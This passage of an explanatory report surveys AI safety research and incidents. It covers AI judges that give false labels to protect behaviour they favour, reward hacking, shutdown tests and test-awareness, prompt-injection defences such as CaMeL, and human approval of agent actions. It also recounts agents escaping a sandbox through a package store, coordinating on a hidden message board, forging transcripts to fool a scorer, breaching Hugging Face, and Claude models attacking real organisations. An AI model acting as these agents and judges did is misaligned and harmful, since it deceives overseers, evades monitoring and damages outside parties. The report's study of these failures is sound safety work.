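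When told that "non-compliant" transcripts would be used to train such behaviour out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. The rate was 17% when it was told this about "compliant" transcripts instead, and 28% when it was told neither. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time in the first case and 3% in the second. In some of its written reasoning, a judge acknowledged the refusal and then chose the false label to protect behaviour it considered right.

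A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors to 7%, mainly because the model then declined to give a label. Under the original definition, models from other companies had error rates of at most 14%, far below Mythos Preview's, but the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about. Nobody has trained the same judge with and without the constitution, so we don't know whether principled training caused the problem. Developers already use AI judges to score training and monitor agents, though, and a judge whose answers depend on their consequences has the flaw that LawZero's Predictor is meant to avoid.

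### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that models which learned to reward hack during training went on to misbehave in other ways too. They reduced this spread with a technique called inoculation prompting, in which they told the model during training that cheating on the task was allowed. This is meant to make the cheating look like something a well-behaved assistant would do in that situation, so that training on it doesn't push the model towards being untrustworthy in general.

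*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) repeats the comparison. Misalignment rose clearly in training runs where the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never did. But models that cheated with permission scored about the same on misalignment as those that had never cheated. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated nearly 100% of the time during training with a prompt that permitted it, and almost never once the experimenters removed the prompt.

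*Shallow Beliefs* also tests a more ambitious method, intended to provide the protection without the prompt. The experimenters first trained a model on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model endorsed this idea even under hostile questioning, but the misalignment still spread. This contrasts with Anthropic's work on the constitution, where training on documents did change behaviour. The result suggests that a model can learn a principle well enough to defend it in conversation, yet not follow it when a later stage of training rewards something else.

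Inoculation prompting is already in commercial use. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites Anthropic's reports of using the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It also cites a finding that the technique only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

Mixing ordinary conversations into harmful training data may only appear to remove misalignment, because standard tests can miss what remains. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked eight general questions 100 times each, and repeated the whole procedure with at least three separately trained copies. When insecure code made up a fifth of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When they asked for answers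 in a format that resembled code, the rates rose to 22% and 31%.

Inoculated models had the same weakness. Prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt, including some that meant the opposite, brought out the misconduct. The effect was smaller but still present when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, both of which are closer to what AI companies do. Dubiński and colleagues trained the models on examples instead of using the large-scale reinforcement learning that produces reward hacking in practice, so the rates may not carry over. They still recommend the techniques, provided that developers don't treat a test that finds no misalignment as proof that it has gone.

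### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also try to make a model less capable of harm, regardless of how it tends to behave. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the non-profit research group EleutherAI and partners including the UK AI Security Institute trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models were identical except that some were trained without documents that a filter had linked to biological weapons risks. The filter used a list of about 6,000 terms and, in some versions, a small AI classifier that rechecked suspicious documents. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%.

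On about 1,200 multiple-choice questions about background knowledge relevant to such weapons, the best-filtered models did little better than guessing, and their general knowledge barely suffered. Filtering matters most for models with downloadable weights, since users can easily remove trained refusals. When the researchers retrained the filtered models on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific papers, the models recovered some of the missing knowledge but still scored below the unfiltered model.

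Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable data and the skill to use it could now undo that protection for less than $100. Their own experiment used models that work with proteins instead of text, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with viral proteins left out of the training data. Filtering harmed performance on viral proteins more in larger models, which is encouraging, but further training restored the lost performance at every size for about $80 at most.

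An agent may not need retraining to regain the filtered knowledge. When EleutherAI's researchers put the relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered model answered nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Unlike a chatbot without internet access, an agent that can search the web can look up what it didn't learn in training. The protection filtering provides therefore depends on what the harness lets the agent access. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can control that access and prevent outsiders from retraining the model.

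Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists hacking as an unsolved case, because attacking and defending computers require much the same knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, so it is not an obvious way to remove a tendency to deceive. Anthropic researchers have described an alternative that confines dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses) to separate modules inside the model. The developer can switch these modules on or off, so it could give a vaccine laboratory access to knowledge that it withholds from everyone else.

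### How low a rate can a test establish?

Each of these experiments shows that a training choice changes how often a model behaves unsafely in a test. Preventing catastrophe requires unsafe behavior to be extremely rare in real use, which is much harder to show.

Four of the seven models in the shutdown experiment by Biyani and colleagues complied every time on the developers' sessions, in 3,000 trials each. If a model's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

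*(1 − p)ⁿ.*

The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is about 5% when the failure rate *p* is 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean trials rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in a thousand. At that rate, if a million agents each received one request to stop, about a thousand could ignore it. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million clean trials. The 3,000 trials also reused the same 50 sessions, so they provide less evidence than 3,000 independent trials would.

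Most of those thousand failures would be trivial, such as an agent finishing a piece of code before stopping. But nobody knows what fraction would be serious, and none of these experiments measures it. The failure rate also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with a version that its developer had optimised for long reasoning, and found the optimised version less safe on several measures.

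More trials don't help if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them than in real use. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models in the blackmail scenario treated it as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as fiction would. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, so there is no sign that noticing improved its behaviour, though the numbers are tiny and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

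Biyani and colleagues used recordings of real work partly to make their tests harder to recognise. They had two other AI models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The two sets of benchmark tasks averaged at least 0.92 both before and after the request to stop. The developers' sessions averaged 0.43 before the request and 0.79 with the shutdown exchange included, close to the same models' estimate of 0.81 for transcripts from actual use. This is probably as good a disguise as anyone has managed for a shutdown test, but the score nearly doubled once the transcripts included the shutdown exchange, the only part in which the model's behaviour counted.

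## Experiments on limiting what an agent can do

Operators can limit the damage a model could do when it misbehaves, even if nobody can show that it does so less than once in a million times. Computer security has an established rule for this called least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) extends the rule to agents, recommending that operators fit an agent's permissions to its current task, adjust them as the task changes, and require explicit authorisation for anything beyond them.

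### Narrow tools and isolation

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise the open issues in one software repository. The agent needs two tools, both read-only and restricted to that repository. Developers are often tempted to grant far more access because agents are valuable for their flexibility, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains. That paper lists several places to set a limit: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what the tool may act on, how much data comes back, and how much authority passes to a helper agent. For example, a company could let an agent make payments only to existing suppliers and only up to $50.

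Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether eleven models would, on their own, choose tools that gave only the access they needed. Each of the 544 simulated tasks came with six tools that could do the job, three of which gave more access than the job required. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might read the calendar or search a whole workspace, including emails and files. Six of the models used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%.

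The researchers also made the narrow tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to permissions. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 tasks. In 13 tasks it switched to a broad tool after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two. The agent had permission to use every tool on the list, and trying a stronger one after two failures isn't outrageous. But the agent in the electricity grid example was in much the same position when no permitted action would meet its target.

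Instructing the model to prefer narrow tools helped only a little once the tools began to fail, but further training on that preference helped substantially. An operator can also remove the broad tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes that limits outside the model hold whatever the model does. However, they don't change what the model would choose without them.

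The strictest limit is isolation. An agent in a sandbox with no network connection can't attack anyone else's computers, as long as the sandbox contains it. In July 2026, a sandbox failed to do so. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Without a network, an agent also can't send email or look anything up online, so it can't do many of the tasks people want agents for.

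### Following an email through CaMeL

An agent that reads its user's email has access to private data and also receives text from strangers. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A language model receives the user's instructions and strangers' text in one stream, and nobody knows how to make it reliably obey only the user.

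In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a defence called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) that doesn't rely on the model to tell them apart. It builds on a two-model design by the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, follows a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

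1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and never sees the email. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, finds Bob's address in it and sends a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It fetches the email and marks it as untrusted.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools. This model may return only an email address.
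4. The address inherits the untrusted mark because it came from the email. Such marks, called capabilities, record where a piece of data came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the address against a security policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The privileged model never reads the instruction, and the quarantined model reads it but can't send anything. The worst the quarantined model can do is return the wrong address, which the policy check is meant to catch.

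CaMeL guarantees that text from outside can't add a step to the program. The text can still influence which existing branch runs and what data goes into a step, so the system also depends heavily on its policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical analysis of such systems, adds that CaMeL offers no sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary programs.

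CaMeL is designed to protect an agent from manipulation by outsiders, not to contain an agent with harmful aims of its own. It relies on the privileged model to write a program that serves the user. If training had left that model with a harmful aim, the model could put a harmful step into the program, and the interpreter would run that step unless a policy forbade it. For example, a policy that allows email only to trusted contacts would block a message to anyone else, whether an outsider or the model itself was behind it. The design therefore offers some protection against a misaligned agent, but only from harms that the policies cover.

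### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office work, banking and travel. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini completed 77.2% of tasks without protection and 52.6% with CaMeL, while the success rate of a standard set of attacks fell from 6.9% to 1.8%. In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system the paper proposes.

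Some of this loss comes from models that work poorly within the design. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that CaMeL, when run with MiniMax-M2.7, usually retrieved the information it needed and then stopped before finishing the task. An agent that does nothing also resists every attack, so a low rate of successful attacks is weak evidence for a design unless the agent also completes its tasks.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which one agent delegates work to others. Putting CaMeL on every agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Stronger models also seem to benefit less from the protection. Without it, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and not once in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. But these attacks were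 fixed, and other testers who adapted their attacks to the target have had some success against every leading model they tried. CaMeL may therefore still be useful for stronger models, because its guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the testers thought of.

### Successors to CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that a team of agents can be vulnerable even when each agent has its own protection, because the record of which data is untrusted may get lost when one agent passes work to the next. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, keeps instructions and outside data in separate channels throughout. It reduced the average rate of successful attacks from 0.2% to zero, but lowered task success on the delegation tasks by a further 3.2 points.

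In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model has to write its whole program before the agent sees the screen, so it must allow for every window that might appear. The programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that never ran. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. In this setting, the guarantee covers which actions run but not the data they use. It is also hard to write a policy for clicks, because a click might close a window or delete a file depending on where it lands.

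Another extension, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), checks the whole program before any of it runs. In the paper's example, a security team forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only on reaching that step, perhaps after hours of work. CaMeLoT translates the program into a mathematical model and examines every path through it. If some path lacks the approval, the privileged model receives that path as a counterexample and rewrites the program. This is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues want from a verifier, but for a single task.

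### Asking a person

A simple alternative is to make the agent ask for permission before it acts. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users aren't reading them.

Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the organisers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 86.4% of the testers approved it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

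An AI classifier that automatically reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 commands it let through, the testers caught only six. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own code. But real users don't seem much more careful, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically.

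People did better in Yan's (2026) experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. For a second group, a model screened the actions first and flagged all seven, but participants still approved 46% of them.

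A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Late recruits all joined this group, so assignment wasn't fully random. Some of the overreach was mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but about a third of the participants who reviewed each action individually let the assistant read private messages.

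Yan's participants saw few requests, written in plain language, while Anthropic's testers saw many technical ones. This may explain the gap, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. The explanation fits Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users reject 39% of the overall plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. Human approval is probably most useful for a few important decisions, especially irreversible ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends stronger warnings or a second confirmation for irreversible decisions. Limiting approval to a few decisions conflicts somewhat with least privilege, because an agent with narrow permissions has to ask more often.

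### How much autonomy to allow

Operators can also limit how much an agent decides for itself. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, who work at Hugging Face, divide AI systems into five levels:

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
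| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | Which tools are available |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Which tools are available |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it starts |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people grows with each level of autonomy, because errors compound over many steps and people have fewer chances to catch them. At the first four levels, developers control the code the system can use, so they can, for example, block contact with outsiders. A system that writes and runs its own code can cause breaches that nobody foresaw. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error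 by comparing different warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy to weigh against these dangers, and would allow only systems over which people keep some control.

How much this proposal would prohibit depends on the definition of full autonomy. Claude Code routinely writes and runs new code, so it seems to belong at the table's top level. But Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exempt an agent in a secure sandbox. The proposal would then be only as effective as those constraints. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reserve the term for systems that can develop their own objectives, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that no fully autonomous agent is yet in operation.

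The main objection to partial autonomy is that it gives up much of agents' usefulness. Mitchell and colleagues accept that systems become more helpful at each higher level of autonomy because they need less guidance. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automatic check submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't, although busier programmers may be more likely to turn it on. Others argue that highly autonomous AI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control of even the most general systems.

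That reply is convincing for missile warnings, where a mistake could kill millions and a person has time to check, but less so for routine programming, where most mistakes are reversible. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A company could therefore choose a different level of autonomy for each job, and run even the strongest model at a low level.

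### The software that enforces the limits

A limit outside the model can guarantee that a particular action won't happen, whatever the model's aims. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested this by inserting harmful tool calls directly into an agent's work, as if the model had turned hostile. It used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the result depended mainly on the software enforcing the limit. Depending on software more than on the model is a great advantage when nobody can verify the model's aims, but a flaw in that software would expose every system that relies on it.

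*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems. Twelve enforced their rules without leaving the decision to an AI model, but none had a proof that its enforcement was correct. The five commercial agents it examined often made users choose between frequent permission requests and an automatic reviewer they could not inspect or control.

Limits reduce an agent's performance less when more of its job can be specified in advance. An agent that only installs approved patches on listed servers loses little from narrow permissions, whereas Foerster and colleagues' agents, which had to cope with whatever appeared on a screen, lost at least 43% of the performance of leading models. Operators are also most likely to fail to prohibit a dangerous action when the job is open-ended. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a framework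 from Singapore's government technology agency, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) expect significant risk to remain even after an organisation adopts several controls.

Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* that external limits won't be enough as agents become more autonomous, and that agents must learn to anticipate and avoid harm themselves. They are probably right about harms that nobody can list. But safety would then depend again on training, whose results are hard to verify. Engineers can inspect the software that enforces external limits and, if it is small enough, prove that it is correct.

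## What incident investigations and audits have found

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found flaws in the software that enforced the company's limits, escaped a test, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This is probably the best-documented case of its kind, because OpenAI and a team of outside investigators both published long reports on it. With a real failure, we can ask which earlier decision would have prevented the damage.

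OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specific weakness in a program to obtain a secret text called a flag. Every agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access, but it could install software from an internal package store that could go online to fetch packages. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

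### From a missing file to an attack

OpenAI traces the first signs to 8 May, during training, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online documents it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the package store and failed. On 12 May, another agent couldn't get a protein database file it needed, so it left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Agents that found such notes began to leave their own, and the store became an unofficial message board. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the store, and they used the board to share what they learned.

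An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the store, a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken it over, so it rebuilt the store and withdrew their credentials, which also erased the board. The leaders in charge of that response didn't know about the board or understand its importance. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

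Agents were back on the internet within about a day. That evening, one concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing to a new board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 participants and over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

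The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task itself. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they began a large joint effort to learn how the scorer worked and deceive it. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to risk failing their own tasks if doing so would give the rest useful information.

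The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. Over the next three days, about 700 agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, gained full control of at least one and copied private code and data. The intrusion gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and received full marks.

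No safeguard at OpenAI ended the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July, when agents were breaking into its own research systems, and it connected the two break-ins a day later.

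Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets during that last episode, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A monitor is a much less independent safeguard if the system it watches can obtain its credentials.

### Which earlier choices would have mattered

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt one another's goals. It also cites gaps in OpenAI's safeguards and the company's slow response to early signs.

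The reward hacking began in training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to publish a post showing a particular time on a website that had no setting for this. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common as a training run progressed, as one would expect if training was reinforcing it. Grading how agents completed tasks, as well as whether they did, would have removed some of the incentive. But OpenAI points out that developers often want agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide which ones count as cheating. Better grading would probably have made the attack less likely, though nobody can say by how much.

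The figures on impossible tasks are more striking. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Task for task, an unsolved one was therefore about

*(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47*

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Part of the reason may be that agents worked longer on hard tasks, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the board. A task that nobody has solved also isn't necessarily impossible, although ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way.

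OpenAI could have deleted the 198 tasks, but it would then have had no way to notice the first model able to solve one. It would have been better to reward agents for correctly reporting that a task can't be done. The same remedy would have let the controller in the electricity grid example score well by admitting that it couldn't meet its target. Someone has to know which tasks really are impossible, though, because an agent that earns credit for every claim of impossibility will soon claim that every task is impossible.

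OpenAI could have prevented the message board without changing the agents' inclinations. An agent that installs software needs to read from a package store, not write to it, but OpenAI had given many workloads the same credentials for a store where each could read what the others wrote. Least privilege would have meant a read-only store, or a separate one for each agent. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents achieved things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have managed alone, so the choice of store permissions might have mattered a great deal. After the crash in early July, OpenAI tried a partial fix, removing the shared credentials and blocking the routes it knew about, but the agents had a new board within two days.

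Wijk and colleagues examined the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack and found that over 90% quickly joined in. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and wrong, but reasoned that it would help their peers. A few agents refused, including one that wrote that the others' activity was "clearly unethical. We won't." Another recognised that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The refusals show that training had given some agents limits, but they did little to protect Hugging Face because hundreds of other agents carried on.

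OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal programming agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be generous, since the company has worked on its monitors since then with knowledge of what happened. A more serious doubt is whether staff would have acted on the alert, since they had received one on 27 June, traced it to the right test and let the test continue.

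Kapoor and Narayanan expect warnings to come before catastrophes, and here they came more than six weeks before the breach. But OpenAI had no rule, set in advance, for who must stop the agents and when. It has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts if they can't identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, a rule that would have had little downside in June.

### How much the outsiders could check

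Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 full transcripts and the contents of the message board, and they checked the coverage by tracing 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them. They estimate that they saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. METR and Redwood took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI supplied.

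Their account is therefore fairly strong on what the agents did that week. It doesn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI handled the incident, so most of the evidence about which earlier choices would have helped comes from OpenAI alone. Their agreement limited them to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and allowed the company to remove non-public information. They say they noted any removals that mattered to their conclusions.

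There was too much text for the investigators to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they can't rule it out.

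At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false records of what an agent had done, so some of the evidence was unreliable. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. Every forgery the investigators found was a small and obvious test, and a more skilful one would have been harder to spot. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless OpenAI means a different set of records.

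### Anthropic's incidents and what reruns changed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests had left the connection open, so the models got online without escaping the test environment.

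| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | Considered the possibility, then decided that it was in a simulation |
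| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three models and the research model was the newest. Anthropic cautioned that three cases weren't a controlled comparison, but it found the pattern encouraging. It also judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had acted on false information.

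Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of this after restarting the models from particular points in the transcripts to see what else they might have done. The research model, which had stopped in the original run, kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by luck. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the target was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, stopping only when the proof was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

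Anthropic now describes the problem as recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It concedes that it shouldn't have inferred Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written. Accurate instructions would have been enough if the models had only been misinformed, but a model that explains away inconvenient facts needs different training, or a barrier that doesn't depend on what the model thinks is real.

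In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models took such action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result may be weak evidence of how they would treat a real target.

Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen did so reliably. Another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case. This was a common-cause failure, because the model's faulty argument that everything was simulated misled both the model and the monitor.

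The simplest safeguard would have been to disconnect the test from the internet. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. OpenAI's barrier had flaws that nobody had known about. Anthropic had a safe design but relied on it without checking that the barrier was in place. It was missing, and a routine check of the connection before each test would have revealed this.

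### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. The test began four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the institute's finding of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. None succeeded, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. The actions occurred in 10 of the attempts, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

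*AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

The most worrying of Anthropic's own incidents also involved Mythos 5. Anthropic reported in July that, early in that run, the model reasoned that publishing the malicious software would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real and went ahead. In September, Anthropic said it planned to assess the transcripts of the British test as well.

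### The objection that the safeguards were off

All of these organisations had removed safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and had asked the agents to hack something. One could reasonably object that this tells us little about the products people use.

Good evidence supports part of this objection. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safety filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked its three main incidents. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

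But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. Proportionally, it would have left seven attackers instead of 700, and it took only one agent to find the credentials. Seven agents would have achieved far less than 700 sharing their discoveries, so the benefit might be greater than the proportion suggests. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary.

The objection also doesn't account for the fact that nobody had asked these agents to hack anything. The agents that left the first notes in May were looking for a protein file, and the agent that first probed the store was filling in a spreadsheet. They were in training and lacked the safeguards of a finished product, which OpenAI acknowledges is often true of its research workloads. The most capable models spend their first months in research settings, so safeguards that exist only in the finished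 product don't cover that period.

Agents also overreach outside hacking tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions, and METR believes that most of the 24 cases it took from public documents happened during real work. These cases were much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. The objection seems right about how often and how badly agents misbehave, but wrong if it means that they do so only when someone switches the safeguards off.

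### An audit of four companies

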